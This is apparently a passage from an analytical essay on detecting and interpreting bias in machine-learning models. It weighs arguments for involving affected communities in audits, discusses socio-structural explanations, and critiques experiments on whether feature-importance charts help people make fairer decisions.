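1. Nobody can detect a highly context-dependent property without rich and relevant interpretive resources.
2. Being a particular type of bias, such as a gender bias, is a highly context-dependent property.
3. Technical experts working mostly alone will not always have the resources to choose and adapt an explanation method for a particular type of bias.
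4. Leaving detection to technical experts is therefore unreliable.

Huang and colleagues think that nobody can identify a bias by examining a model alone, just as nobody can identify a king just by examining him. He is a king only in relation to a kingdom, and he could lose his throne without changing in any other way. Similarly, two models could apply the same mathematical function to an input that stands for gender in one model and for experience in the other. Only one of them would have a gender bias, and an analyst would have to look outside the models to find out which. A gender bias can also work through childcare in one system and through access to health care in another, so no fixed checklist will identify every case.

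The claim about technical experts depends on who chooses an explanation method's simplifications, because mathematics alone does not determine them. Hancox-Li and Kumar (2021) point out in *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* that game theorists described some of the assumptions behind Shapley values as "mathematically convenient". A team that has never heard of a certain bias is unlikely to choose a method suited to detecting it.

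The people who suffer from a bias may know about it, but Huang and colleagues give two reasons, both from the philosopher Miranda Fricker, why that knowledge may not reach the team. In testimonial injustice, prejudice leads listeners to believe a speaker less than they should. In hermeneutical injustice, society lacks the concepts that a group needs to understand its experience or describe it to others. Huang and colleagues accept that outsiders can sometimes acquire this knowledge and that some technical experts come from marginalised groups.

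The argument's strength depends on what "detect" means. An analyst who didn't know what a table's columns stood for could still discover that two of them together lowered some people's scores by 80 points. She would need social knowledge only to recognise this as a bias against Black women. If detection includes that recognition, the argument is much more convincing, but detection then includes part of what Huang and colleagues call interpretation.

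A technical team that "will not always have the resources" to recognise bias is also not necessarily "unreliable". A team that could recognise 99 out of 100 biases would sometimes lack the resources, but it would still be quite reliable. The conclusion therefore needs evidence about how often technical teams miss biases, which one hiring model built for the purpose cannot provide.

### Whether searching can replace social knowledge

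Huang and colleagues consider the objection that their hiring model was artificial. They reply that its bias was non-linear, depended on two attributes together and affected a small group, all of which are common in real biases. They add that switching to another explanation method would not solve the problem, because that method would make different simplifications and miss different biases.

Another objection is that experts could search exhaustively for the effects of race and gender. Huang and colleagues reply that outsiders have never heard of some biases, and that information about race and gender can take many forms that are hard to flag without social knowledge. This reply is stronger for résumés than for tables with columns for race and gender, where software can check every combination. In a résumé, the relevant information might be a college, a sports club or two years spent caring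 for a parent, and somebody has to think of these before software can test them.

A language model may now be able to suggest which factors to test for bias. Arcuschin and colleagues used one to propose factors that might influence a screener, and found a preference for Spanish speakers. This weakens the claim that technical teams will find only the biases they already know about. But the researchers could not determine whether Spanish counted as a skill or as a sign of ethnicity, so the finding was still hard to interpret. And because language models learn from what people have written, they are least likely to suggest a bias that the people it harms cannot yet put into words, a situation known as hermeneutical injustice.

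Even where social knowledge is necessary, the people who have it may not need to join the audit. In Huang and colleagues' example of how their proposal would uncover the bias against Black women, the technical team learns about the history of intersectionality and then averages SHAP values within subgroups, without any Black women taking part. The example is good evidence that social knowledge helps, but the team could have learned it from a book or a course.

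### Socio-structural explanations

Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, describe what social knowledge can add to an explanation method's results. They propose "socio-structural" explanations, which explain a model's outputs partly by the institutions, norms and distribution of resources around it. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A teacher decides in advance that a class will get one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs, and Mary gets the A. She got it because hers was the best paper and the rules allowed only one A. The originality and thoughtfulness of her paper are not enough to explain the grade, because other students may have written original and thoughtful papers too.

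Their main case is an algorithm that American hospitals used to decide which patients should get extra care. It used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. Obermeyer and colleagues found that care for Black patients cost an average of $1,800 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The algorithm therefore gave Black patients lower risk scores, so they had to be much sicker than white patients to qualify for extra care.

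Suppose a white patient and a Black patient each have four chronic conditions, and last year the white patient's care cost $9,000 and the Black patient's cost $7,200 (invented figures). An attribution chart would show that lower past spending reduced the Black patient's score. This is accurate, but a doctor could take it to mean that the Black patient is healthier. The socio-structural explanation is that Black patients have had worse access to care and their communities have received less investment, so low spending can mean unmet need.

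Such an explanation requires several kinds of evidence:

- To show that the score understates need, researchers must compare patients with the same score using a measure of health that does not depend on spending. Obermeyer and colleagues did this and found that the Black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness.
- To show why less money went to Black patients, researchers need evidence on matters such as insurance, distance from clinics and the treatments that doctors offered. Smart and Kasirzadeh cite longstanding racial inequities but do not estimate how much each one contributed.

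The health comparison alone is a good reason to stop using cost as a measure of need. The causes matter for deciding what else to change. New clinics would help if distance was the problem, but not if doctors were offering Black patients fewer treatments.

Smart and Kasirzadeh also invent a hiring model that recommends men for executive jobs. SHAP attributes +0.4 of one man's score to ten years of leadership experience and +0.2 of one woman's score to seven years. Auditors then find that the model deducts 0.1 for each year of a career gap longer than six months. Among the women, 40% have such gaps, averaging 2.5 years, compared with 10% of the men, whose gaps average one year. The average deduction is therefore 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 for women and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for men. The socio-structural explanation for the difference is that society expects women to do most of the childcare.

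The auditors' other findings are harder to connect to the scores. The training data came from a company whose executives were 85% male, which could have led the model to score men higher, but someone would have to test whether it did. The model also does not use applicants' locations, although family duties restrict some women to jobs near home. That restriction could explain why those women have less experience, but it does not show that the model treats women differently.

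Where the connection holds, it suggests remedies that the SHAP values would not. Smart and Kasirzadeh propose capping the credit for continuous experience, adding training profiles of successful executives who had career gaps, and having a person review any candidate who ranks lower mainly because of a gap. They acknowledge that socio-structural explanations are not useful in every situation and require expertise from several disciplines, and that many machine learning practitioners lack the training or time to produce them.

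### Who takes part in an audit

Huang and colleagues want people from different backgrounds, especially marginalised groups, to take part in designing and using explanation methods. They also want auditors to run several methods that simplify in different ways, so that each can reveal what another misses. Hancox-Li and Kumar recommend testing explanations in realistic situations on the people who will use them. They cite a study in which many data scientists trusted SHAP charts they could not describe correctly. In *Towards Feminist Intersectional XAI*, Klumbytė, Piehl and Draude (2023) propose that designers ask who benefits from an explanation, who can understand it and what it leaves unexplained.

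Applied to the résumé screener, these proposals might look like this.

| Stage | Who could take part | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to test | Applicants from groups the screener may disadvantage, and people who advise them | The list of identity cues, for example by adding a gap for caring work |
| Choosing methods | The same people and the technical team | Which groups the auditor reports separately, and which methods she combines |
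| Interpreting results | Applicants, recruiters and social scientists | The list of possible meanings that the auditor goes on to test |
| Presenting explanations | People who would receive them | Wording or charts that readers misunderstand |

Taking part early matters because an applicant who sees only the finished chart has little chance to question how the auditor made it. State and Fahimi warn in *Careful Explanations* that explanation methods can produce knowledge that people outside computer science find hard to contest.

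Participation also raises practical difficulties, and Hancox-Li and Kumar caution that it is not a cure-all. Klumbytė and colleagues ask whether their approach could become a definite method for auditors, whether such a method would work in more than one setting, and whether profit-making companies would adopt it. They favour fitting each explanation to its own case over trying to scale the process, but doing so would be expensive for an employer with hundreds of job postings. An auditor would also have to decide whom to invite and what to do when they disagree.

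The best evidence for involving affected people would be cases where they found a bias that a technical audit had missed. Huang and colleagues mention two cases that come close. In the first, Joy Buolamwini, a Ghanaian-American computer scientist, noticed that facial recognition software had trouble detecting her face but not those of her lighter-skinned collaborators. Her experience plainly helped, but she was also a technical expert, and Huang and colleagues do not mention an earlier audit that had missed the problem. In the second, five Black women identified a harm in the General Motors layoffs that the trial court would not recognise, but no AI system or technical audit was involved.

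Buolamwini could compare the software's response to her face with its response to her collaborators' faces. A rejected job applicant usually sees only her own rejection, so she may suspect bias but be unable to distinguish it from bad luck. She can often still suggest what to test. Researchers could measure the value of such suggestions by planting unfamiliar biases in some test models but not others, then comparing the audits of teams that include affected people with those of teams that don't.

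### Whether explanations help people decide more fairly

Even if affected people help design an explanation, a recruiter or loan officer may be the one who acts on it. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reports that, in AI-assisted decisions generally, explanations have rarely enabled a person and an AI system to do better together than either does alone. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) describes an experiment in which explanations listing important features made people rely on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong, while example-based explanations improved their decisions.

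In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) analysed responses from 350 Americans who used a biased model's predictions to help them judge whether loan applicants would repay on time. The model predicted that 60% of the men and 40% of the women would repay on time. Some participants saw each applicant's gender. Others instead saw the applicant's university, which could act as a proxy for gender because some applicants had attended women's colleges. About 60% of the participants also saw a chart of how much each feature had contributed to the prediction.

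Everyone judged ten applicants, learned that the model approved women at well under 80% of the rate for men, and then judged ten more. Some of those who saw universities also learned how closely each one was associated with women or men.

The table shows how much each change affected participants' ratings of the model's fairness and the parity of their own decisions. Parity is the approval rate for women divided by the rate for men. The model's parity was 0.67. An asterisk marks a statistically significant effect.

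| Change | Fairness rating, gender shown | Parity, gender shown | Fairness rating, university shown | Parity, university shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding charts | −0.89* | −0.13* | +0.11 | −0.10* |
| Disclosing the bias, no charts | −0.29 | +0.09 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Disclosing the bias, with charts | −0.01 | +0.09 | −0.43* | +0.10* |
| Disclosing the bias and the universities' link to gender, no charts | – | – | −0.42* | +0.06 |
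| Disclosing the bias and the universities' link to gender, with charts | – | – | −0.66* | +0.16* |

Charts that showed gender helped people notice bias, but charts that showed a women's college did not. Both led participants to approve fewer women, which made their decisions less fair. Seeing that a model is unfair is evidently not enough to stop people from following it. One participant wrote, "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

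Explaining what the universities stood for reversed the harm but did little more. Participants with charts and full disclosure made decisions about as fair as those of participants who had neither, with a difference in parity of only 0.03. Goyal and colleagues therefore recommend disclosure to put charts in context, but do not recommend charts to make decisions fairer. Every participant judged the second set of applicants after a disclosure, so practice could explain part of the improvement. However, parity did not rise significantly among those without charts, which suggests that practice alone had little effect.

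The charts also raised participants' accuracy, by 4 percentage points when they showed gender and 2 points when they showed universities. But participants became more accurate by following the model's bias, because Goyal and colleagues had assigned genders to real loan records so that women were less likely to have repaid on time.

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They asked 48 Americans, half of them Black and half white, to grant or deny parole using profiles adapted from the COMPAS data, with criminal histories equalised across race and sex. Each participant made some decisions alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The gap in the table is the absolute difference between a participant's accuracy for men and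 women, or for Black and white candidates.

| | Alone | With AI recommendation | With recommendation and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Gap by sex (points) | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Gap by race (points) | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Gap that chance would produce (points) | 27 | 19 | 14 |
| Usability score out of 100 | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

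The gaps fell by more than half, and Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made people fairer. But the number of decisions also rose from 8 to 32, which shrinks the gaps that arise by chance. If someone judges four men and four women, getting one more of the men right creates a 25-point gap. With 16 of each, it creates a gap of about 6 points. The row for chance shows the gaps expected from an unbiased participant who is right 60% of the time for every group, and the reported gaps shrink just as those do.

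Daish and colleagues say that a simulation they ran before the study found no significant effect from the different numbers of decisions, but that is hard to reconcile with this calculation. The gap by sex also fell as much as the gap by race, even though the charts concerned only ethnic bias. We would expect this if the number of decisions was responsible. Comparing eight decisions from each condition would be a fairer test.

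The study's design limits what it can show, because the researchers generated the bias charts with random numbers and made the recommendations right as often as wrong. The charts therefore could not help participants spot bad advice. Participants identified the amount of bias correctly 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time.

### Checking an interpretation

The loan experiment also shows how people can misinterpret an explanation. When a chart showed a negative weight for a women's college, one participant wrote, "The applicant didn't go to a good college". But Goyal and colleagues had chosen colleges with similar rankings, so the participant had invented a legitimate-sounding reason for a bias.

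People who know about discrimination can also wrongly infer it from an explanation. An auditor who knows that a city's housing is racially segregated may assume that a postcode penalty must be about race, when the screener has learned to score short commutes higher. Her claim about the city may be true even if her claim about the screener is false. Huang and colleagues say in a footnote that whether a particular perspective leads to the truth is an empirical question.

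She can check each interpretation by working out what it predicts before running new tests. If the penalty is about commuting, it should depend on an area's distance from the office, whereas if it is about race, it should depend on the race of the people who live there. She then gives the same résumé an address in each of four areas.

| Invented scores | Short commute | Long commute |
|---|---|---|
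| Mostly white area | 70 | 68 |
| Mostly Black area | 58 | 56 |

Here a long commute lowers the score by 2 points and living in a mostly Black area lowers it by 12, so the commuting interpretation explains little of the penalty. The screener's scores might still reflect income if the mostly Black areas are also poorer. The auditor could test this by comparing areas with similar incomes but different racial compositions.

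Predictions can also help test claims about society. Smart and Kasirzadeh repeat three explanations that the philosopher Sally Haslanger considers for why women remain economically disadvantaged: they are less capable, they choose children over careers, or institutions and norms hold them back. All three are compatible with women earning less. But if free choice explained the gap, cheap childcare should do little to narrow it, while if women lacked alternatives, it could narrow the gap a lot. An auditor who blames career-gap penalties on unequal childcare duties should look for this kind of evidence.

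Independent readers provide another check. The auditor could give the same explanations to several people who work separately, and include some from unbiased control models to see who finds discrimination everywhere. She should also correct for agreement by chance, for example with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is how often two readers agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. Suppose each reader attributes 80% of the patterns to race. By chance they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of them. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375, which is much less impressive than 80% sounds. Readers who share a false assumption will also agree with one another, so the auditor should choose people with different backgrounds.

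Historical records can correct an assumption that every reader shares. For example, the record of General Motors' seniority rule corrects the view that the layoffs singled out Black women. For a résumé screener, useful records include past shortlists, instructions to recruiters and the reasons people gave for leaving jobs. These records may omit the people an auditor most needs to know about, such as women who never applied because they expected rejection.

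Checking could become unfair if auditors demanded proof only from the people who report a bias. Huang and colleagues warn against making marginalised groups prove that their knowledge is worth hearing. An auditor can respect this by applying the same tests to every interpretation. For example, an employer who says a postcode penalty reflects commuting time would also have to predict the four scores.
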